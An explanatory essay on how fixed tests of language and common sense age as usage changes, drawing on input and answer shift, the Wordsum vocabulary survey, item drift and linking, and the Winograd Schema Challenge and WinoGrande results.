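# How tests of language understanding and common sense go out of date as language changes

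## What a fixed language test measures, and five ways it can go out of date

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. For each item, the test's makers record the answer they consider correct, called the gold answer. A model's score is usually the share of items on which its answer matches the gold answer. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and customers and governments rely on them to decide what the model is good for.

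Commonsense tests, a large family of benchmarks, require everyday knowledge that nearly everyone has but seldom states. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on everyday cause and effect, gives a typical example. A man broke his toe, and the model has to pick whether the more likely cause is that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The answer marked correct is the hammer. The item doesn't explain that hammers are heavy or that toes break, and readers don't need it to.

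Most benchmarks are fixed. Their makers collect the items once, and every later model answers the same ones, so a score from this year can be compared with one from five years ago. But the items date from a particular time, and people keep changing how they write.

### Why a fixed test should go out of date

The general argument runs in four steps:

1. Usage changes. People coin words, give old words new meanings and start to take new things for granted.
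2. The items of a fixed test are a sample of usage from the time when its makers collected them.
3. Readers take a score on the test as a claim about what a model can do today.
4. So the gap between the score and the model's present ability grows as the test gets older.

A statement of the argument from 2020 came with its own remedy, TuringAdvice, a test made from the last two weeks of posts.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is a claim about developers' habits. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers infer general traits such as reasoning or language understanding from scores on static tests, and keep reporting the same few tests whatever their customers use the models for.

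The fourth step needs more support than the other three give it. It holds only if models do worse on new usage than on old, and a model with recent training data may not. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the gap grows. In some areas it grows very fast. *Still Fresh?* (2026), a study of tests for document search, compares two snapshots of the code repository of LangChain, a software toolkit. The repository held 11,037 documents in October 2024 and 3,628 a year later. But the argument assumes, without evidence, that everyday physical and social knowledge also changes noticeably during the life of a benchmark, and it may not.

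A fixed language test can go out of date in five ways, two of which come from changes in language or the world. In input shift, people write different sentences than before. In answer shift, the same sentence or question now has a different correct reading or answer. The other three would occur even if language stopped changing. They are saturation (leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them), contamination (items or their answers are in a model's training data) and shortcuts (accidental patterns in the items give the answer away).

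### Input shift and answer shift

Let P_t(x) be the probability that a sentence or question written at time t is x, and let P_t(y|x) be the probability that y is the correct reading of x at that time. A test from year 0 samples its items from P_0(x) and its gold answers from P_0(y|x). Input shift is a change in P_t(x) while P_t(y|x) stays the same, and answer shift is a change in P_t(y|x).

Both are kinds of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is given later. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, calls the first "covariate shift" and the second "label shift" or "concept shift". Its example of the second is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The shift in that example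 comes from a change of subject, but the review also lists the passage of time as a cause. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, adds job titles, fashion and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as categories that change with usage.

In 1995, most readers of the sentence "I left my tablet on the kitchen table" would have pictured a pill. Now most would picture a computer. This is answer shift, in which the most likely reading of a sentence changes although its words do not. People also now write plenty of sentences about a tablet's battery, which nobody had reason to write in 1995. This is input shift. The two often occur together, because a new meaning leads people to write new sentences and to read old ones differently.

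What input shift does to a score is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is right on 95% of old-style sentences and on 60% of new-style ones, and that 10% of the sentences people currently write are new-style. Its present accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%.

The old test contains only old-style sentences, so the model still scores 95% on it. The 3.5-point gap is the share of new-style sentences (0.10) multiplied by the model's shortfall on them (35 points). If the share were 30%, the gap would be 10.5 points. If the model did equally well on both styles, there would be no gap, however much people's writing had changed.

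A gap of 3.5 points can be enough to reverse a ranking. A second model that scores 93% on old-style sentences and 90% on new-style ones would lose to the first on the old test, but its present accuracy would be 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for the first. With these figures, the second model is more accurate once new-style sentences make up more than about 6% of what people write.

Answer shift distorts scores differently, because the gold answers themselves become wrong. If 5% of a test's gold answers have expired, a model that always gives today's correct answer scores 95%, while one that always repeats the old answers scores 100%, so the better model gets the lower score. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive items in tests of factual knowledge were outdated as of July 2025, depending on the test.

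Answer shift is easy to find, though it takes patience, because someone can go through the old items and mark them again. It can sometimes be repaired too. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that adding a label for the domain can turn answer shift into input shift. Adding a date can do the same. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" can become "Who was the prime minister in March 2019?", which has an answer that won't change. Marking the old items again won't reveal input shift, because every gold answer may still be right. The only way to learn what the test is missing is to collect new sentences and try the model on them.

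### Saturation, contamination and shortcuts

In SWAG, a commonsense test from 2018, models had to pick the most likely continuation of a short description. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), the paper that introduced its successor, people scored 88% on SWAG and the best models of the time scored under 60%, but a new model, BERT, soon passed 86%. English had not changed in the meantime, but models had improved, so *HellaSwag* concluded that benchmarks of this kind "cannot be static". The argument from changing language leads to the same conclusion.

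Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, divided by the standard error of that difference. The index approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test of 10,000 items, the index is about 0.70, just inside the range they label high. With the same scores on 400 items, it would be 0.93. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

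That count somewhat overstates saturation in the usual sense, because the index also rises when the top models cluster at a mediocre score. Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study's joint analysis. Part of the effect of size is built into the index, because the standard error depends on the number of items. Before adjusting for other factors, 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, a modest difference that could be due to chance. If a test was good, saturation can mean that models have learned to do the task.

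Contamination produces high scores that are weaker evidence of ability, because a model that saw an item during training may reproduce the answer without any of the ability the item is meant to test. The obvious defence is to keep the items secret, but Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that secret tests saturate less. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were secret, however, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

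Shortcuts are flaws in the items, and HellaSwag is now the standard example. Its wrong answers came from an early text generator and were filtered to keep the ones that fooled the models of the time. Modern models can recognize many of them as gibberish. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the question and left only the four endings. On average, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. One of the larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, still picked the right ending about 62% of the time, compared with 84% with the question and 25% for random guessing. All ten models in one comparison got the same 18% of the items right without seeing the question.

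Chizhov and colleagues do not think memorised answers are the main cause, because many of the models' unchanged choices were wrong, though they cannot rule out memorisation for models whose training data is secret. The same check on Winogrande, a pronoun test, reduced accuracy to chance, as it should, so not all commonsense tests have this problem.

Some gold answers were already doubtful when the tests were published. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports that in over 20% of 250 items sampled from two commonsense tests, the gold answer was not the one people rated most plausible. So anyone who rechecks an old test and finds a fifth of its answers questionable cannot assume that the passage of time caused all of the problems.

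Older tests tend to have more of these problems. Akhtar and colleagues studied a sample of 60 benchmarks, of which 40 had documented defects, from contamination to wrong gold answers. Those 40 were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20. This makes it hard to interpret a comparison between a model's scores on an old test and a new one. If a model scores 95% on the old test and 85% on the new one, language may have changed, the model may have seen the old items, the old items may have had shortcuts that the new ones lack, or the new items may be harder. To measure the effect of language change convincingly, a study has to control for the other three explanations.

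### What counts as common sense, and whether it changes

Researchers do not fully agree on what commonsense tests measure. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) treats common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience to reach ordinary practical goals. Other researchers treat it as a body of knowledge. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions from several decades of research, including one from Douglas Lenat, who spent years entering such knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat defined commonsense statements as ones that would probably confuse or insult another person if you said them aloud to that person. Most of the recent papers in the collection describe commonsense knowledge in a sentence or two and give no defining features.

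This vagueness affects the test items. Do and colleagues distinguish commonsense knowledge, which is unwritten and which people gain from experience and assume others share, from knowledge that can be looked up, such as laws, definitions and scientific facts. Three annotators sorted 100 items from each of two well-known tests. About 27% of the items from CommonsenseQA (give or take 9 points) and 56% of those from CommonsenseQA 2.0 (give or take 10) tested the second kind of knowledge. The boundary is a matter of judgement, and the annotators' agreement was moderate on some labels, but a CommonsenseQA 2.0 item on whether electrons are smaller than mesons is hard to defend as a test of common sense.

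Two tests with the same label and publication date could go out of date at quite different speeds, depending on their mixture of items. A law can change overnight, which makes the gold answer to an item about it wrong. "Mountains are high", one of the study's examples of real common sense, does not carry that risk.

Cui and colleagues state that common sense varies with culture and period. A thumbs-up is friendly in some places and rude in others, and people once thought it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. These examples illustrate the point but don't measure it, and the second is weak evidence that a ten-year-old benchmark is out of date. That change took centuries and concerns astronomy, which most people now learn at school rather than from experience.

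There is better evidence on how far people share common sense at a single moment. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) define common sense as whatever the members of a community believe and expect one another to believe, so their measure needs no fixed correct answers. They used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, who said whether they agreed with each statement they saw and whether they thought most others would. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". The statements were scored on a 100-point scale that combines how much people agreed with how well they predicted that agreement. Factual statements averaged about 9 points more than opinions, and statements about the physical world also scored higher than statements about social life.

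If shared beliefs change over the life of a benchmark, opinions and beliefs about social customs seem likely to change first, and beliefs about physical events, like the dropped hammer, last. But this is a guess from one round of ratings. To measure the change, someone would have to ask people about the same statements again years later.

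## Wordsum: ten vocabulary questions put to Americans since 1974

Researchers have answers to the same vocabulary questions from people surveyed decades apart. The General Social Survey (GSS), which has polled American adults since 1972, first included a short vocabulary test, Wordsum, in 1974 and has repeated it many times since. Each of the ten items gives a word and five possible meanings, and the respondent picks the closest one. In the example on the instruction card, the word is BEAST and the right choice is "animal". The score is the number of right answers.

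The words were already old when the survey adopted them. *The Psychometric Properties of the GSS Wordsum Vocabulary Test* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Haertel, 2007) traces them to a test that Edward Thorndike developed in the early 1920s. In 1942 Robert Thorndike drew two sets of twenty items from that test, and Wordsum's ten come from the first set. Nobody recorded why those ten were chosen. The survey's staff keep the words secret, so contamination is less of a worry than with most tests for language models. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* explains that the staff's policy is to keep the wording of old questions unchanged so that answers from different years stay comparable.

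Malhotra and colleagues found 38 studies from 1977 to 2000 that used Wordsum. Eight of them treated it as a measure of general intelligence, and seven as a measure of vocabulary. Researchers still use it as a stand-in for intelligence. Dürlinger, Goetz and Pietschnig did so in *Do Religiosity and Spirituality Differ in Their Relationship with Crystallized Intelligence?* (2024), with 35,093 respondents surveyed between 1988 and 2022.

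### Why people born after the war score lower

Average Wordsum scores rose from one generation to the next for people born between 1885 and about 1945, then fell for those born later. The fall was puzzling because scores on many other intelligence tests kept rising with each generation, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. Researchers have blamed television, easier school textbooks and a decline in reading, among other things. Dorius, Alwin and Pacheco (2016), in *Twentieth Century Intercohort Trends in Verbal Ability in the United States*, tested another explanation, that the test's words had gone out of fashion.

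The researchers used 20 rounds of the survey, from 1974 to 2012, with 22,684 native-born respondents aged 24 or over. To estimate how often each generation had met the test's words, they looked up all sixty words and phrases (the ten prompts and their fifty answer choices) in Google Books, a collection of scanned books. For each birth year, they averaged how common the words were in print from that year until people born then turned 15. They then checked how much the differences between generations shrank after accounting for this exposure, age and schooling.

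Six of Wordsum's words are easy and four are hard, and nearly all of the postwar decline is in the hard ones. At the same age and level of schooling, people born in 1966–70 got about 0.45 fewer of the hard words right than people born in 1941–45, a large gap given that the average respondent got only 1.1 right. When the model also accounted for exposure, none of the postwar groups differed reliably from the 1941–45 group.

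On the full test, after adjustment for age and schooling, people born before 1900 averaged 7.1 and people born in 1976–80 averaged 5.8. With the further adjustments, the averages became 5.9 and 6.2, putting the younger group ahead. Word exposure explains only part of this reversal. Dorius and colleagues also adjusted for the average schooling of each generation, because someone who finished high school in 1910 was more unusual than someone who finished in 1990. That adjustment accounts for most of the differences among people born before the war, and word exposure accounts for the differences among those born after it.

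Among people born after 1945, exposure explains nearly all the variation in average scores between birth years. Their summary of this result is also easy to misread as a claim about individuals, for whom adding exposure to the model raised the share of variation explained from 27.0% to 27.1%.

The statistical case also has a weakness. Everyone born in the same year gets the same exposure value, so anything else that changed steadily over those years, such as how much children read, could produce a similar result. Adding exposure to the model also roughly doubled or tripled the margins of error on the hard-word estimates for most of the groups born after 1955, which is partly why some of the differences stopped being statistically reliable.

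Google Books is an imperfect record of what people read. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, point out that it counts each book once, so a bestseller has no more weight than a book that hardly anyone read. Scientific texts also make up a growing share of the collection over the twentieth century. In the general English collection, "Figure" with a capital letter, as in a caption, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. A literary word could therefore become a smaller share of the collection even if children met it as often as before.

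### Rival readings of the same survey

Luo and Warren (2023), in *Describing and explaining age, period, and cohort trends in Americans' vocabulary knowledge*, used the survey's data from 1978 to 2018 and reached a different conclusion about the cause. They too found that people born in 1965 or later scored lower than their age and the year of the survey would predict. But television and changes in how common the words were did not appear to affect the trends. Rising education and declining reading seemed to cancel each other out, so the average score stayed fairly flat.

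Twenge, Campbell and Sherman (2019) report in *Declines in vocabulary among American adults within levels of educational attainment, 1974–2016* that vocabulary declined at every level of education, most among people with university degrees, but stayed the same in the population as a whole. Both can be true, because if people who would once have stopped at high school now go to university, the average can fall among graduates and among non-graduates without anyone knowing fewer words. Twenge and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the survey year rather than to when people were born.

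Studies of the same survey can disagree about why vocabulary scores differ between generations, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. A steady drop from one generation to the next can look like a drop over calendar time combined with an effect of ageing, and researchers cannot separate the two explanations without adding an assumption. Alwin and McCammon, in *Aging versus cohort interpretations of intercohort differences in GSS vocabulary scores*, assumed that the survey year had little effect and concluded that ageing explained only a tiny part of the differences.

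If vocabulary did fall among people of all ages at once, the childhood exposure that Dorius and colleagues measured can't be the main reason. The main reason could still be that words are fading from use, if adults keep adjusting to the language around them. Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, found that members of the US Congress do adjust. In 7.9 million speeches from 1873 to 2010, older members were only slightly slower than younger ones to adopt new meanings of words. The average lag was two to three years, according to Dolan (2025), in *Researchers fed 7.9 million speeches into AI*. But picking up a new meaning isn't the same as forgetting a rare word, and members of Congress aren't typical speakers.

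In *Changes in Word Usage Frequency May Hamper Intergenerational Comparisons of Vocabulary Skills*, Roivainen used Google Books to check whether the words in five vocabulary tests had become rarer. Rarer words tended to be harder, with correlations between frequency and difficulty of 0.38 to 0.73. Between the dates when each test's makers set its scoring standards, the median change in word frequency was −8% for Wordsum, −17% for an early version of the Wechsler test for children, and zero for a later version of the Wechsler test for adults.

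An 8% drop is small when some of Wordsum's words are at least ten times as common as others. Dorius and colleagues found that the words in two of the easy items became more common over the century. Roivainen also compared the changes in frequency with the gains in vocabulary scores and found a correlation of 0.33, which could easily be chance with only five tests.

The link between a word's rarity and its difficulty is well supported, but researchers still dispute how much of the postwar decline it explains. Wordsum alone can't settle this because it contains no recent words. A younger respondent who misses an old literary word may know a dozen newer ones that a respondent born in 1900 never met, or may know fewer words overall, and the score would be the same in either case.

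### Item drift

Psychologists use the term item drift when a test question becomes harder or easier over time for people of the same ability. *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* gives two examples from earlier work that compared American students around 2013 with students from about 1980. Fewer of the later students could name the Lone Ranger's sidekick, but more knew the capital of Iraq.

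The simplest model of a test item has one parameter, the item's difficulty. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the difficulty rises from 0 to 1 because the word has faded from use, the chance for a person of ability 0 falls from 50% to 27%, even though their ability hasn't changed. On a test of ten items that all start at difficulty 0, this person's expected score is 5. If four of the items rise to difficulty 1, the expected score falls to about 4.1.

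The formula also shows why drift is hard to detect from the test results alone. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the answers. If all ten items become harder by 1, the results are the same as if everyone's ability had fallen by 1. A researcher can, however, detect an item whose difficulty has changed relative to the others.

Dorius and colleagues found that the difficulties of the Wordsum items had barely changed across generations, and concluded that changes in the test's measurement properties were not behind the decline in scores. Yet they also concluded that the hard words had become less familiar, which ought to make them harder. Both results can hold if the hard words faded together, because most of a shared change would show up as a fall in ability in the kind of model used to estimate item difficulty. The argument that the words became less familiar therefore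 needs evidence from outside the test, such as word counts, and depends heavily on the quality of those counts.

There is little evidence on how fast vocabulary drifts. Juhasz, Devanny and colleagues (2025), in *How adults' experience with words changes over time*, asked successive classes of psychology students how familiar 499 words were and when they had learned them. Over five years, the ratings of 63 words, about one in eight, rose or fell steadily. The students all attended one university, and some of the changes may be due to chance, but the results suggest that part of a vocabulary can shift while an ordinary benchmark is still in use.

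Intelligence tests offer clearer evidence of drift, because they contain many more items and their makers reuse some in new editions. The best-known tests for adults are the Wechsler scales, which combine questions about words and general knowledge with visual puzzles. In 2015, two researchers reported that intelligence was falling in France, based on a recent sample that had done worse than expected on a Wechsler test whose norms dated from 1999. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the data and tested a further sample. Scores had fallen only on the five parts of the test that rely on cultural knowledge. About a quarter of the items in those parts were harder for recent test takers than for people of equal ability in the original sample.

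A related study followed items that appeared, unchanged or nearly so, in the French editions of 1989, 1999 and 2009. RiotIQ's summary of the study, *Flynn effects are biased by differential item functioning over time*, reports that more than half of the items had drifted. Verbal parts tended to become harder, and two visual parts became easier. Most of the changes were small, but together they hid a real rise in scores.

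A commenter under the summary objected that if people no longer know the words, their vocabulary really has shrunk, and a statistical adjustment shouldn't hide that. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure knowledge of those particular words, but weaker if they are a sample meant to represent all the words a person knows, because the sample is then out of date. Another commenter noted that test makers choose which items to keep, so the surviving items may have drifted less than the dropped ones, or at least differently.

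### How testing bodies keep scores comparable

Organisations that run licensing exams can't wait decades to find out whether their questions have become easier or harder. Seo (2017), in *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, describes the routine for exams such as those for American nurses and ambulance crews. After each testing period, statisticians re-estimate the difficulty of questions, but only those that several hundred candidates have answered. If a question's difficulty has shifted moderately in the same direction twice in a row, they average the two estimates. If it has shifted a lot, they remove the question from the next round.

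Staff also write new items every year and mix them, unscored, into the live exam to find out how hard they are. At least every five years, a committee checks the exam against what people in the job now do, which guards against something like input shift.

Replacing items creates another problem, because a score on the new version has to mean the same as a score on the old one. Testing bodies solve it by linking, which puts the two versions on one scale by means of shared items. The scale has no natural zero, so statisticians often set the average ability of whoever took the test to 0. Suppose that an old and a new version share four items, with these difficulties:

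| Shared item | Old version | New version | Old minus new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 |

Items A, B and C all look 0.3 easier in the new version. The most likely reason is that the new group is 0.3 more able on average, so the statistician adds 0.3 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. A new item's estimated difficulty of 1.0 becomes 1.3 on the old scale, and a person's ability of 0.5 becomes 0.8.

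Item D has moved the other way, which marks it as the one that drifted. If the statistician left it in, the average difference across the four items would be 0, hiding the new group's whole gain, much as drift did in the French tests. The method still depends on most of the shared items not having drifted. If A, B and C had drifted together and D had not, the same calculation would have thrown out the only sound item.

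The General Social Survey has experimented with new words. In 2022, about a third of its respondents got a version that shared seven items with the original, since linking scores from the two versions requires shared items. For two of the new words, labeled *wordk* and *wordn* in the data, 74% and 68% of answers were right. Malhotra and colleagues had recommended adding words of moderate difficulty because most of the original ten are either quite easy or quite hard.

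Professional rules don't set an age at which a test expires. The International Test Commission counts a test as obsolete when its theory, content, norms or technical quality no longer suit its purpose, or when using it would lead to wrong decisions (quoted in Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli, 2026, *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*). Vogelzang and colleagues studied 1,752 children at government schools, and 78.5% of them scored in the bottom tenth on the existing Indian norms for a test of visual reasoning. Those norms came from 338 children, all at private schools. The researchers kept the test's items and calculated new norms.

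On this definition, Wordsum can be obsolete for comparing generations even though it may still rank people born around the same time quite well. It is a poor basis for claiming that one generation has a better vocabulary than another unless the researcher can show that the words were equally familiar to both.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

A language model's training data can include novels from the 1920s alongside last year's web pages, so a word that has faded from everyday use may still appear there in thousands of old sentences. The exposure explanation for Wordsum depends on each generation growing up with different language, whereas a model is trained on text from many periods at once.

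For this reason, an ageing test is likely to underestimate young people, who may not know its old words, and to overestimate models, because of input shift. The techniques for detecting drift and linking versions of a test carry over more readily from people to models, and AI tests whose makers regularly replace the questions need them for the same reason that licensing exams do. But a statistician can compare hundreds of human candidates from each period and far fewer language models, many of them trained on much the same text.

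## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a commonsense test used up within a decade

Wordsum's hard words seem to have become harder for people as they faded from print. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a commonsense test for computers, had the opposite problem, because its questions stayed easy for people and computers learned to answer them. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed the test in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In 2016 no program could do much better than guess, but by the end of 2019 the best one got about 90% right.

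### How one word changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, enough to change what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example that Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers have to rely on what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

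A program taking the test sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between two answers. The pairing defeats any simple trick that doesn't depend on the changed word. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so it will average 50%, the same as guessing.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions for a valid schema:

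1. The two sentences are the same except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Each sentence has a natural reading on its own, and the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each.
4. The meanings of single words don't settle the matter. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]" fails, because pills can't be pregnant.
5. Word association doesn't settle it either. A racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
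6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand, ideally so easy that a reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out the test in detail in their 2012 paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They called a schema that meets the fifth condition "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text shouldn't help much. They thought it wildly implausible that statistics about the words "feared" and "advocated" would let a program switch from one answer to the other. Because people answer by using background knowledge, Levesque and colleagues expected that a program would need it too, and thought the most promising approach was to write that knowledge down in a formal language. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it", though they felt that a program using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test.

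Some researchers doubted from the start that success would mean much. Kocijan and colleagues quote a February 2011 email in which Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it. Vid Kocijan built what he and his co-authors describe as the first system to do much better than chance while he was a graduate student.

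Valid schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The version researchers usually report results on has only 273 sentences.

### From 58% to 90% in three years

The test had one public contest, in July 2016, which offered a $25,000 prize. Under the rules published by Commonsense Reasoning, a group that promoted the contest, the first round used pronoun problems taken from real texts such as children's books. Only programs that scored at least 90% would go on to a second round of Winograd schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on the organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, that there were four contestants and that the best score was 58% on 60 problems.

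The 58% that people often quote as the starting point isn't a score on Winograd schemas, because no program reached them. It is also hard to distinguish from luck. If each problem had two possible answers, a program that guessed would get 35 or more of the 60 right about one time in eight.

Kocijan and colleagues collected the later results:

| Date | Program | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2016 | Best contest entry | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
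| 2018 | Custom-built language models | 273 schema sentences | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with practice on similar problems | 273 schema sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with practice on WinoGrande | 273 schema sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without special training | 273 schema sentences | 88.3% |

RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT, and WinoGrande is a much larger set of similar problems. People also score below 100%, getting between 92% and 96% right in most of the schema studies that Kocijan and colleagues list. One study reported 86.5% in a footnote that doesn't describe how the researchers tested people.

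### Why the scores rose

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers who set out the test in 2012, concluded that it had failed as a measure of common sense. Its designers had wrongly assumed that if people need common sense to resolve a pronoun, a computer must need it too. The evidence Kocijan and colleagues gave that models still lacked common sense came from systems much weaker than today's, but their point about the assumption doesn't depend on that evidence.

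Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tried to find out what the models were doing instead. One possible explanation was the training data. WinoGrande came with about 40,000 training problems, some of which supply facts that the original schemas were meant to test. In one schema, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. A model trained on a WinoGrande sentence about steel being harder than wood would already have the fact needed to solve that schema.

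Elazar and colleagues removed the effect of practice by testing models that had learned only from ordinary text. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the two sentences in each pair. For example, the model had to choose whether a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because the trophy is too large or too small. On WinoGrande problems, RoBERTa chose correctly 55% of the time, but it got both sentences right in only 12.5% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

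Those two figures imply that RoBERTa chose the same word for both sentences in about 85% of pairs. Its choice seems to have depended mostly on the word itself, not on the noun the word described. Results on the original schemas were better. ALBERT, another model of that period, got both sentences right in 58% of pairs without training on the task. Elazar and colleagues gave this result less weight because they had found shortcuts in the original schemas.

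They found the shortcuts by removing parts of the sentences. With both nouns deleted, the trophy example becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody should be able to answer. After further training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa still got 61% of the original schemas right with the nouns deleted, and 65% when given only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. Kocijan and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees. Still, scores of 61% and 65% on incomplete sentences don't explain most of the gap between 50%, which is chance, and 90%.

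Elazar and colleagues also objected to scoring each sentence separately, which they considered too lenient. When they gave credit only for pairs in which both answers were right, the practised RoBERTa's score on the original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. But arithmetic alone predicts a fall of about that size. If a test-taker gets 89.7% of sentences right and the errors fall at random, the share of pairs with two right answers is

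0.897 × 0.897 = 80.5%.

By the same calculation, a person who scored 92% would drop to about 85%. The stricter score is a better measure because it gives less credit for guessing or habitually favouring one answer, but the drop isn't evidence that RoBERTa relied on shortcuts.

Contamination is the remaining explanation. Levesque and colleagues had called their schemas Google-proof because they assumed nobody had posted the answers online, but the collection then went on the web with its answers. GPT-3's training data contained some of the test questions. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts showing that one large public collection of training text contains 58% of the schema sentences and another contains about 30%. The trophy sentence appears in hundreds of articles about AI. RoBERTa could answer it with both nouns missing, and Elazar and colleagues suspected that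 the model had memorised the sentence.

The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the rise from 58% to 90%. Practice on similar problems probably mattered most for RoBERTa, which scored about 18 points higher than the BERT system of six months earlier, although RoBERTa was also a better model. Practice can't explain GPT-3's 88%, because GPT-3 had no such practice. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis by Elazar and colleagues doesn't cover models like GPT-3.

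### WinoGrande and its filter

*WinoGrande* (2019) was an attempt to rebuild the test on a much larger scale. Experts wrote only three schemas an hour, so the researchers paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, with a blank in each sentence in place of the pronoun. Other workers checked the sentences, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 passed. The published collection has about 44,000.

People who write thousands of items tend to leave patterns that they can't see themselves. For example, the positive-sounding option may too often go with the positive-sounding ending. To remove such patterns, the makers designed a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

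1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, then discard those problems. Use the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 or so into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Train 64 very simple classifiers to predict the right answer from those numbers. Each one learns from a different random set of 10,000 problems and then predicts the answers to the rest.
3. For each problem, work out what share of these predictions were correct.
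4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest shares, as long as each share is above 75%.
5. Repeat until a round finds fewer than 500 problems to remove, or fewer than 10,000 are left.

If 45 of 50 classifiers correctly answer a problem they hadn't trained on, its share of correct predictions is 90% and the filter will probably remove it. The reasoning is that a classifier this simple can't be using common sense, so it must have found a pattern. The filter left 12,282 problems, of which 1,767 became the test set.

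The first results suggested that the filter had worked. RoBERTa scored 59.4% after training on 800 problems and 79.1% after training on about 41,000, while people scored 94%. The check with deleted nouns gave a score of 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

But the filter judged sentences one at a time and often removed only one of a pair, which undid the protection that pairing gives. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the sentences in the filtered set have no partner. Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 78% on the full set of development problems but only 71% on those that still had partners, so the unpaired sentences were probably easier. Some problems were also poorly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank was square, which gives away the answer because the tablecloths are already described as square.

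Two years later a model scored about 91%. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 94.7%, slightly above the human score. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6% and GPT-5, with its reasoning mode off, scored 83.5%. Stronger models have come out since.

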